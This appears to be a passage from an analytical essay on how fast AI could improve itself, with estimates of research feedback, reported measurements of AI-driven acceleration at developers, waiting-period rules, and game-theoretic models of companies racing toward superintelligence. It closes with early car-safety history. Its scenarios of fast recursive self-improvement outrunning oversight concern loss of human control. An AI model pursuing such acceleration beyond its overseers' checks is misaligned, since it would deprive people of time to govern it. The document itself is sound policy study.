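Eth and Davidson think software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 3, five doublings take about ten weeks. If *r* is 0.7, they take about ten months. Even then, software would become 32 times more efficient in under a year, starting from AI that can already do all AI research. Governments could therefore have very little time even if progress fizzles.

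Estimates of *r* are based on past research by humans. The research group Epoch compared growth in the efficiency of image recognition with growth in the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson put *r* at roughly 1 to 4.

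### Computing power as a natural brake

All of that history comes from years when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason, which puts the tipping point well inside the range. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to very rapid software progress, though not a decisive one. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

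Others think limited computing power would slow takeoff more. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, accounting for this limit cuts the effective ratio by about a factor of three, to below one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this kind of argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. Some software improvements seem to work only at larger scales, so researchers with a fixed number of chips might never find the next ones.

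Training time also limits the speed of takeoff. If a new model takes two months to train, the feedback loop can't repeat every week. But developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A thirtyfold improvement in efficiency could allow a training run that uses ten times as much effective computing power and finishes in a third of the time. Some improvements need no new training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Their model holds hardware fixed, but the supply of chips would keep growing, which makes an explosion more likely than the model implies.

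### What the companies measured in 2026

Until 2026, people could argue about the loop only from such models and from history. That year, the companies started publishing figures on how much AI contributes to its own development.

Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code as a few years before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to work out what this implies, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In every version of the calculation, coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the growth in AI-written code shows the technology is helpful rather than "a great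 leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

Measuring the resulting models avoids some of this trouble. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They tracked an index of test scores that included unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI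 was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable excuse, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

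The other striking number is a 7.1-fold increase in how fast OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's record of this loss appears in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

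This does not show that AI research is going seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and caught up on computing power it had not been using. Loss also doesn't measure the effect of the later stages of training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

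Still, the new pace matters whatever caused it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics when their loss fell to about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

### Reasons to doubt a fast takeoff

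These figures show that AI is speeding up research, but they don't measure *r*. The loop explodes only if each gain makes the next one come sooner. In the 2023 talk, Davidson described a view common among economists, whose extreme form holds that no amount of extra thinking could make progress more than two or three times as fast, because something else would always be in short supply. METR's estimate of about two is as consistent with that view as with the early stage of an explosion.

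Informal polls at Anthropic slightly favour the economists' view. Employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, while the company as a whole had sped up about twofold. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If they are even roughly right, however, most of the extra productivity is being lost between the individual and the finished model, and waiting for chips to run experiments is an obvious possible cause. METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress in the following twelve months and found no evidence of significant ones, but was not very confident in this conclusion.

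Sceptics also argue that real work is messier than the tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, observes that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. Using OpenAI's own data, Naam finds that the length of task its agents can complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. An agent that is fairly reliable on single tasks can still fail at most whole projects. If a project consists of five consecutive tasks, and nobody checks or repeats any of them, an agent that succeeds at each task 80 percent of the time finishes about one project in three, and one that succeeds half the time finishes about one in thirty. But METR found the acceleration at Anthropic while humans were still running the research with AI as an assistant, so the loop can speed up considerably before any AI can do the whole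 job alone. Forecasters have also underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Even if AI software improves quickly, physical technology may not. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring takeoff by the pace of physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. Suppose AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in these fields by 2028. On the fast view, software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and that AI then invents centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop has to include robots and chip factories, so takeoff takes years and people can see it coming. Many who don't worry about AI expect no takeoff at all,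 only somewhat faster research. The 2026 measurements cover only software, so they can't settle how fast physical technology would then advance. They do make it harder to believe that AI has no appreciable effect on the speed of AI research.

### A waiting period as a brake

Davidson suggested in 2023 that people might deliberately slow the loop by insisting on staying involved, a further bottleneck he called a big hope. A rule requiring a waiting period would also slow it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. This wait is separate from the postponed training run. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he wants Congress to require, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own. Freedom Bunker's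 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend the legal wait.

Suppose each generation of models takes half as long to build as the one before: 120 days, then 60, 30, 15 and 7.5. The totals below assume the company must wait after each generation before starting the next, with 75 days representing the middle of Amodei's range.

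| Days needed, waits included | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five generations | 232.5 | 302.5 | 607.5 |
| Next five generations | 7.3 | 77.3 | 382.3 |
| All ten | 239.8 | 379.8 | 989.8 |

A 14-day wait adds little to the first generation, which takes 120 days of work, but by the tenth the work takes about six hours and the wait is nearly all of the total. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when it would otherwise be fastest. If each generation depends on the one just before it, a company can complete at most 26 a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 75-day wait, however capable its AI becomes. The longer wait would stretch ten generations from eight months to more than two and a half years, turning a fast takeoff into one that gives governments some time to respond.

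If the loop fizzles, the same rule costs little and achieves little. That makes it attractive to people who can't agree on *r*.

Recent practice at Anthropic suggests that the length of a wait before using new models in capability research already matters. The company finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, roughly one a month, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A 14-day wait after each model would have ended before the next was finished. A 75-day wait would have kept the July model out of capability research until at least mid-September, when its successor was finished or nearly so.

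The value of a delay also depends on what people can do with it. Two weeks is enough to run a set of tests and perhaps notice something odd. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 78 days, about the middle of the range Amodei wants. The comparison is rough because METR was assessing the pace of research, not the safety of one model, but outsiders who needed about that long would have barely started when a 14-day wait ended.

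### Gaps in the rule

Older models keep working during the wait, although the table assumes that research stops. Suppose the new model could help produce its successor in 60 days, while the old one would need 120. In a 14-day wait, the old model does as much as the new one would have done in seven. The successor then arrives after 67 days instead of 74, so the rule delays it by a week. If the wait is long, the old model might finish the successor before the new one is allowed to begin. New models could then appear more often than the table implies, although each would still have to wait before contributing anything.

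Exempting safety research from the two-week wait makes sense, because the wait is mainly for studying the new model. The exemption also gives safety researchers the best available assistant two weeks before their colleagues get it. But its limits are hard to enforce, because some work serves both safety and other research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Tools that detect faulty experiments are useful for both kinds of research. Unless someone outside the company can look at what the new model is doing, the company decides for itself which projects count as safety research.

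The rule also applies only to newly trained models that advance the frontier, so a developer could improve an existing model through many small updates without starting the clock. Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on loss and other measurements partly addresses this problem. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, however long that took. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A limit on loss alone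 would encourage developers to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Finally, other developers do not have to wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". In a fast takeoff, one developer's waiting period slows worldwide AI progress only if that developer is ahead of everyone else or others adopt the rule, as Amodei acknowledges in his request to Congress.

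### When delay is worth most

Delay during takeoff has two advantages over earlier delay. Researchers can test their methods on the dangerous models themselves, and governments tend to act once they have something to react to. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also values earlier delay highly. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

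The main objection to early delay is that it may make the later takeoff faster. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, unused computing power piles up. When training resumes, the next model can be much larger than the last, and people lose the chance to learn from the models in between. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given this as one reason to prefer reaching powerful AI sooner.

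Suppose half of AI progress comes from software and half from computing power, which was Davidson's guess in 2023 for the previous five years. Developers then pause for six months, during which all software research stops but computing power keeps growing. When they resume, they can quickly make up the half that comes from computing power, so they end up three months behind. People have gained six months with today's models and lost three with the slightly better ones that developers skipped. The pause is worthwhile if a month with today's models is worth more than half a month with those better ones. If software research continues during the pause, developers lose less ground and capabilities jump further when it ends. Lorica reports a similar worry that companies under pretraining limits could use the time to find better training methods.

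gw's explanation of OpenAI's loss curve, if it is right, is a real case of this. Nobody at OpenAI chose to hold pretraining back, but two years of poor progress followed by a sudden catch-up is what the objection predicts. The analogy is incomplete, because OpenAI's models went on improving by other means during those two years.

A longer delay lets more computing power accumulate. Epoch estimated, according to Davidson, that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that stops for a year can return with four times as much, while a 75-day wait adds about a third and a 14-day wait about 5 percent. Each new generation also uses the accumulated computing power before the next wait begins. The objection therefore applies much less to short, repeated waits than to a single long halt. It also applies less to a long halt if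 the halt covers the building of data centres or leads investors to order fewer chips.

Hurrying might also make takeoff faster. As software approaches the physical limits of what a given set of chips can do, *r* must eventually fall. Eth and Davidson infer that the sooner AI can automate its own research, the more likely *r* is to still be above one when it does. Rushing would leave fewer spare chips at the start of takeoff but more software improvements for AI to find. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so it would be rash to give up months of certain delay now for a gentler takeoff that may not come.

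Instead of slowing down now, a developer could promise to slow down when a stated danger sign appears. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit not to cross a threshold, such as software progress at five times its recent pace, without strong security and outside oversight. The difficulty is noticing the danger sign in time. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. In the example with no waiting period, that is long enough for the second through fifth generations.

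## Does one developer's restraint calm its rivals or hand them the lead?

Suppose two developers are equally likely to be first to build superintelligence, and whichever is first has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One of them spends more time on safety, which cuts its risk to 5 percent but lowers its chance of being first from 50 to 40 percent. The total risk falls from 20 to 14 percent, with 2 points from the careful developer (40 percent of 5) and 12 from its rival (60 percent of 20). But if the rival responds by doing less safety work, so that its risk rises to 30 percent, the total returns to 20 percent. If the rival instead copies some of the new safety methods and gets its risk down to 15 percent, the total falls to 11 percent.

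The result depends on how much safety the developer gains, how much of its lead it loses and how its rival reacts. In this example the lost lead can't do any harm by itself. As long as the rival's risk stays at 20 percent, the total would be below 20 even if the careful developer had only a 1 percent chance of being first, because the rival is no more dangerous than the developer used to be. A lost lead matters when the rival is worse. Let *p* be the developer's chance of being first before it holds back and *q* its chance afterwards, let *s* and *s′* be its own risk before and after, and let *r* be the rival's risk, which stays the same. Restraint lowers the total risk if

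*q* × (*r* − *s′*) > *p* × (*r* − *s*).

Each side is the amount of risk that the developer removes by sometimes beating its rival. Restraint makes a victory safer but less frequent.

The rival's reaction is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and most of the theory is about predicting it.

### The basic race model

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team draws a random ability level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent, however careful the losers were.

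A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices. The calculation is simplest if no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is now the safety level all teams choose. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε whenever the team would have won anyway, which, with *n* teams, happens one time in *n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

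The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know every team's. The table applies them to a race in which μ is 2, so ability can affect the score twice as much as safety can.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody's ability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
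| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more hostility adds to the danger. So do more teams, unless teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than it does in the table. In that case, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of teams' abilities also adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second team divided by the hostility level, *e*. With full hostility and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. This is a simple version of what Carlsmith calls burning a lead.

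*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in this model a firm that cuts its safety encourages its competitors to do the same. Raising safety likewise encourages competitors to raise theirs. If two fully hostile teams choose at the same time, knowing neither their own ability nor the other's, and μ equals 1, both settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If one team instead commits to full safety first and the other sees this, the other team's best reply is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, because it is now the likely winner and has more to lose from a disaster. The total risk falls to about 12 percent. The team that committed also benefits, since its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25 to 33 percent.

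Restraint can calm a rival even when the two teams hate each other, but only if the rival believes the restraint will last. Once the rival has raised its safety level to 0.82, the first team would do best to cut its own to about 0.7. A rival that expects that cut has less reason to be careful.

The model fits a fast takeoff in that the first AI decides everything. But the teams choose only once, so none can slow down after seeing a danger sign. The model also leaves out the sharing of safety methods, which would let a losing team's work make the winner safer.

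### Rivals that can watch each other

Real companies can change their speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms' AI stays within what safety research can handle. If either firm goes further, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

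If the danger is low, the firms race, and a promise to hold back permanently will not last. If the danger is high enough, a firm does better to slow down at least briefly, even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and mutual restraint are both stable. Both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's expected profit is about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced all along. That loss is small, but it would differ under other assumptions.

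Even when restraint works in this model, the follower keeps going at full speed until it has caught up. The leader therefore has to give up its lead before its rival shows any restraint, and a company that thinks it is the only careful one would find that hard to accept.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose two firms have agreed to develop at half speed, and each can hide a new model for six months. A firm that secretly goes at full speed will gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. Their conclusion is consistent with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because that finding is about firms that cut corners when they know a rival is close behind. Evaluators would instead let a firm know that its rival is keeping its promise,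 which gives the firm a reason to keep its own.

A fast takeoff might leave no time to retaliate. If takeoff lasts two months and firms learn about each other's models after three, the threat to start racing again won't deter anybody. The firms' profits also grow smoothly with their AI's abilities, and there is no point at which one firm can take over the world and shut the other down.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can stop only once. These firms stop earlier if the technology is more dangerous. This suggests that publishing good evidence that the next generation of models is dangerous might slow a careful developer's rivals more than pausing would. The developer would also give up much less of its lead.

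### One company out of three

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares restraint by one company with a rule that binds all of them. Three companies race through an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, figures that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and treats as illustrative. A common rule that suited the companies' joint interests would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. If only one company adopted that pace and the other two carried on as before, Gan's formulas give a risk of about 61 percent, so one company's restraint would achieve about one fifth of the reduction that the common rule would.

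Gan finds that the other two companies would respond to a large cut by slowing down part of the way, so the true figure in the model is somewhat lower. Their response to a small cut depends on the prize for winning the market. A company whose rival holds back is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, but a little extra speed may also improve its chances more than before. With three companies, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if it is less. With only two companies, the rival always slows down. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly three times that worth, so a small cut by one company neither slows the others down nor speeds them up.

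The companies also race harder when they have to do more safety work. If all three must devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, they raise the share they devote to making AI more capable from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Voluntary measures that improve safety without limiting speed could be undermined in the same way.

Gan's figures are a poor guide to a fast takeoff. The model cannot reproduce the assumed race if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, and its companies compete for customers rather than control of the world. The model also counts the danger from each company's project until that project is finished, even if another company finished years earlier. In a race to a singleton, the two companies that kept racing would finish before the third, so the third company's caution might never matter.

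### How people behave in a race

Companies may not calculate the way they do in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had more than 300 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe, move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or drew the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

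The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

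If both patterns are real, they favour restraint. A careful player sets a safe example and lets the opponent get ahead, and both should make the opponent more careful. But the careful player falls behind and becomes more tempted to gamble. The players also risked only their own winnings, and the company boards that decide how fast to develop AI may behave differently.

### Promises with penalties

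In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) asked whether developers would keep voluntary safety promises. In their model, developers compete in pairs over many races and tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most. In the main examples, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and spends nothing on precautions, but it may lose all its gains.

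If the chance of losing everything is above 78 percent, developers learn to be safe without any help. If it is below 33 percent, they do better on average when all of them take the risk. Between these figures, they would do better if all of them were safe, but they drift into being unsafe.

Han and colleagues then let each pair promise in advance to develop safely. A developer can refuse without penalty, but if it agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. These agreements greatly reduce unsafe development in the middle range, and where the risk is low, developers remain free to take it. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers keep their promises to partners who also promise, punish those who cheat, and race against anyone who refuses.

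The penalties have to be severe. In the main examples, they cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, some developers make promises in order to break them. When an institution does the punishing, cutting a cheat's speed by 0.5 instead of 1 also gives weaker results. Developers join this scheme voluntarily but can't opt out of the penalty. A government or a chip supplier might be able to slow an AI company by two thirds. A rival usually can't, so the result offers little support for a promise that a company makes alone and can withdraw at any time.

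In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can be worth taking. That would be absurd if the disaster killed everybody. The developers in the model can also learn over many races which strategies work. In a fast takeoff there may be only one race, and a penalty for taking risks would be useless unless it came before that race ended.

### When the winner also loses

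In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, argues that people who call AI development an arms race are often describing the wrong game. She compares three games, and in each, a player who builds loses 1 unit by doing so. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. In a "suicide race", everybody loses 10 units if anyone builds. In the third game, there is an even chance of each of these outcomes. The table shows one player's average result.

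| Game | Rival holds back: build / hold back | Rival builds: build / hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | +9 / 0 | −1 / −10 |
| Suicide race | −11 / 0 | −11 / −10 |
| Even chance of either | −1 / 0 | −6 / −10 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building, whatever the rival does. Holding back is always better in the suicide race, so a player who understands the game has no reason to build just because somebody else might. In the third game, the best choice is to do what the rival does, so restraint can spread if each player believes the other will hold back. Anthropic hopes for something similar with its "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety measures.

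With Grace's numbers, a developer whose rival holds back does better by building only if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, that threshold rises to 90 percent. If destruction is instead ten times as bad as losing to a rival, the first threshold drops to about 8 percent. The second stays at 90 percent because one builder already creates all the danger, and a second adds none.

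That assumption matters a great deal, because a second racer adds to the danger if it makes both developers hurry. Suppose that destruction is a loss of 100 units, that one builder creates a 20 percent chance of it, and that two create a 30 percent chance. Against a rival that is certain to build, a developer loses 28 units on average by holding back and 31 by building, so holding back is better even though the rival wins the race.

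Safety work can help even a rival that ignores all appeals to slow down. In one of Grace's more detailed examples, the rival puts everything into speed, so a player who puts everything into safety cannot finish first, but half the benefit of that player's safety work reaches the rival. The player should still concentrate on safety, because making the certain winner half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety. The example depends on the rival using the work, and a rival in the last weeks of a fast takeoff may not take the time to read it.

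Players also act on their own estimates of the danger. A chief executive who puts the chance of destruction at 2 percent is in an arms race even if the true figure is 50 percent. Grace acknowledged in TIME that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care far more than the public about which company wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause, and accounts for uncertainty about the technology, the winner's advantage, and the harm from losing control. If the players disagree about the danger, evidence that changes the more optimistic player's mind may help more than an example of restraint.

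### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that even a country that cares only about itself should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. They begin with the view they oppose, in which each of two countries gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. With these scores, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

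They lower the value of a race between the two countries from 2 to 1, because speed raises several risks, including war and the misuse of AI that works as intended, and leaves less time for safety research at each level of ability. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. A rival only slightly behind could still defend itself, steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. And if AI improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up, the winner is more likely to lose control of it.

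If its rival holds back, a country now scores the same whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 point for racing too and 0 for holding back. Racing is never the worse choice, so these payoffs support holding back only if doing so makes the rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, particularly if countries also use agreements, inspections and perhaps threats. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. Including it could make a race between the two countries worse than defeat, and holding back would then be better even against a rival that is certain to race.

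### Who fills the gap?

The case for staying in front requires only that a careful developer be safer than whoever would take its place. Suppose a careful company has a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe and a 70 percent chance of being first, while its reckless rival has a 50 percent risk. The total risk is 22 percent. If the careful company halves its own risk but its chance of being first falls to 50 percent, the total rises to 27.5 percent. Halving its risk lowers the total only if its chance of being first stays above about 62 percent. With the leading American companies only a few months apart, that chance could quickly fall below 62 percent.

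Rivals might also fill the gap. If a careful company withholds a model, its customers can buy a rival's, and its investors and impatient researchers can move there too. The rival then grows faster than it otherwise would have. Grace reports, in setting out the other side's case, that appeals for caution may also work best on people who were already careful. People who fear an authoritarian state's victory, even if its AI is obedient, will put *r* higher still.

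Openly released models strengthen the objection. Anyone can download them, so a follower can start close to the leader without paying to develop its own model from scratch. A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, or steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 is enough to stop the most determined states. If others can copy or steal a company's models, its lead gives it little extra time for safety work.

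But when a leading company postpones its next model, or keeps it secure and unreleased, followers that depend on copying have less to copy, so they slow down too. Leaks make a lead hard to keep, which also makes it harder for any project to get far enough ahead to form a singleton. Gan finds that if every company immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead by going faster. Real releases come late and leave things out, and they also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model does not include.

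It is also uncertain whether China would try to take the lead if an American company held back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that American efforts to win could provoke it to try. They recommend that the United States improve safety both alone and with others. If they are right, a company that speeds up because of China may help create the rival it fears. But China's intentions could change quickly if its leaders came to believe a fast takeoff was imminent, and they might then see an American company's restraint as an opportunity.

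The argument for keeping careful companies ahead also depends on those companies staying careful. Suppose the company in the example speeds up to protect its 70 percent chance of being first, and its own risk rises from 10 to 40 percent. The total risk becomes 43 percent, well above the 27.5 percent that resulted from its restraint. A lead makes the world safer only if the leading company eventually gives up some of it by slowing down. In a fast takeoff, the company would have to do so within days or weeks, while unsure how far behind its rivals were.

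Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. Grace compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person starts to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else would. How rivals respond is partly an empirical question, and their conduct in the autumn of 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI held models back, is better evidence about it than any of these games.

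## What does the history of car safety show about voluntary measures?

Cars became much safer through a long series of small steps, none of which would have been enough alone. In 1960, 28,183 people died in American cars and light trucks, or about 4.3 for every 100 million miles driven. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that the rate had fallen 81 percent by 2012, to about 0.8. The padded dashboard was worth adopting in 1956 even though people would still die in crashes. By analogy, AI developers might eventually make a large difference by adopting one imperfect safeguard after another.

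An example in Kahane's study shows how the steps combine. Suppose 1,000 drivers die in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology. Steering columns that absorb energy would reduce the deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. If all the drivers also wore lap-and-shoulder belts, deaths would fall by another 42 percent, to 510. Air bags would reduce the remaining deaths by 25.3 percent, to about 381. Together the three devices would prevent 62 percent of the deaths, though none would prevent half of them alone.

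But safer vehicles explain only part of the fall in the death rate. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology, including greater use of seat belts, reduced the risk by 56 percent between 1960 and 2012. Everything else, such as better roads, less drunk driving, faster ambulances and a smaller share of young drivers, reduced it by 57 percent. Together, they cut the rate to 19 percent of its original level (0.44 × 0.43). The analogy also depends on how much of the improvement in vehicles car makers made voluntarily and how much the law required.

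### Ford tries to sell safety

In September 1955 Ford introduced its 1956 models with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly in a crash. Seat belts and padding were optional extras. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, reports that Ford set aside a third of an advertising budget of nearly $22 million to promote safety. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, argued inside the company that the government would soon intervene if car makers did not act by themselves. Ford's main rival, General Motors (GM), had said it would not offer belts, but Ford's voluntary step led it to sell them as an option by late autumn.

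GM's Chevrolet began to pull ahead of Ford in sales at the end of December, and in late January Ford's management ordered its publicists to play down safety and promote styling and performance. By late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford museum's page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* repeats that conclusion.

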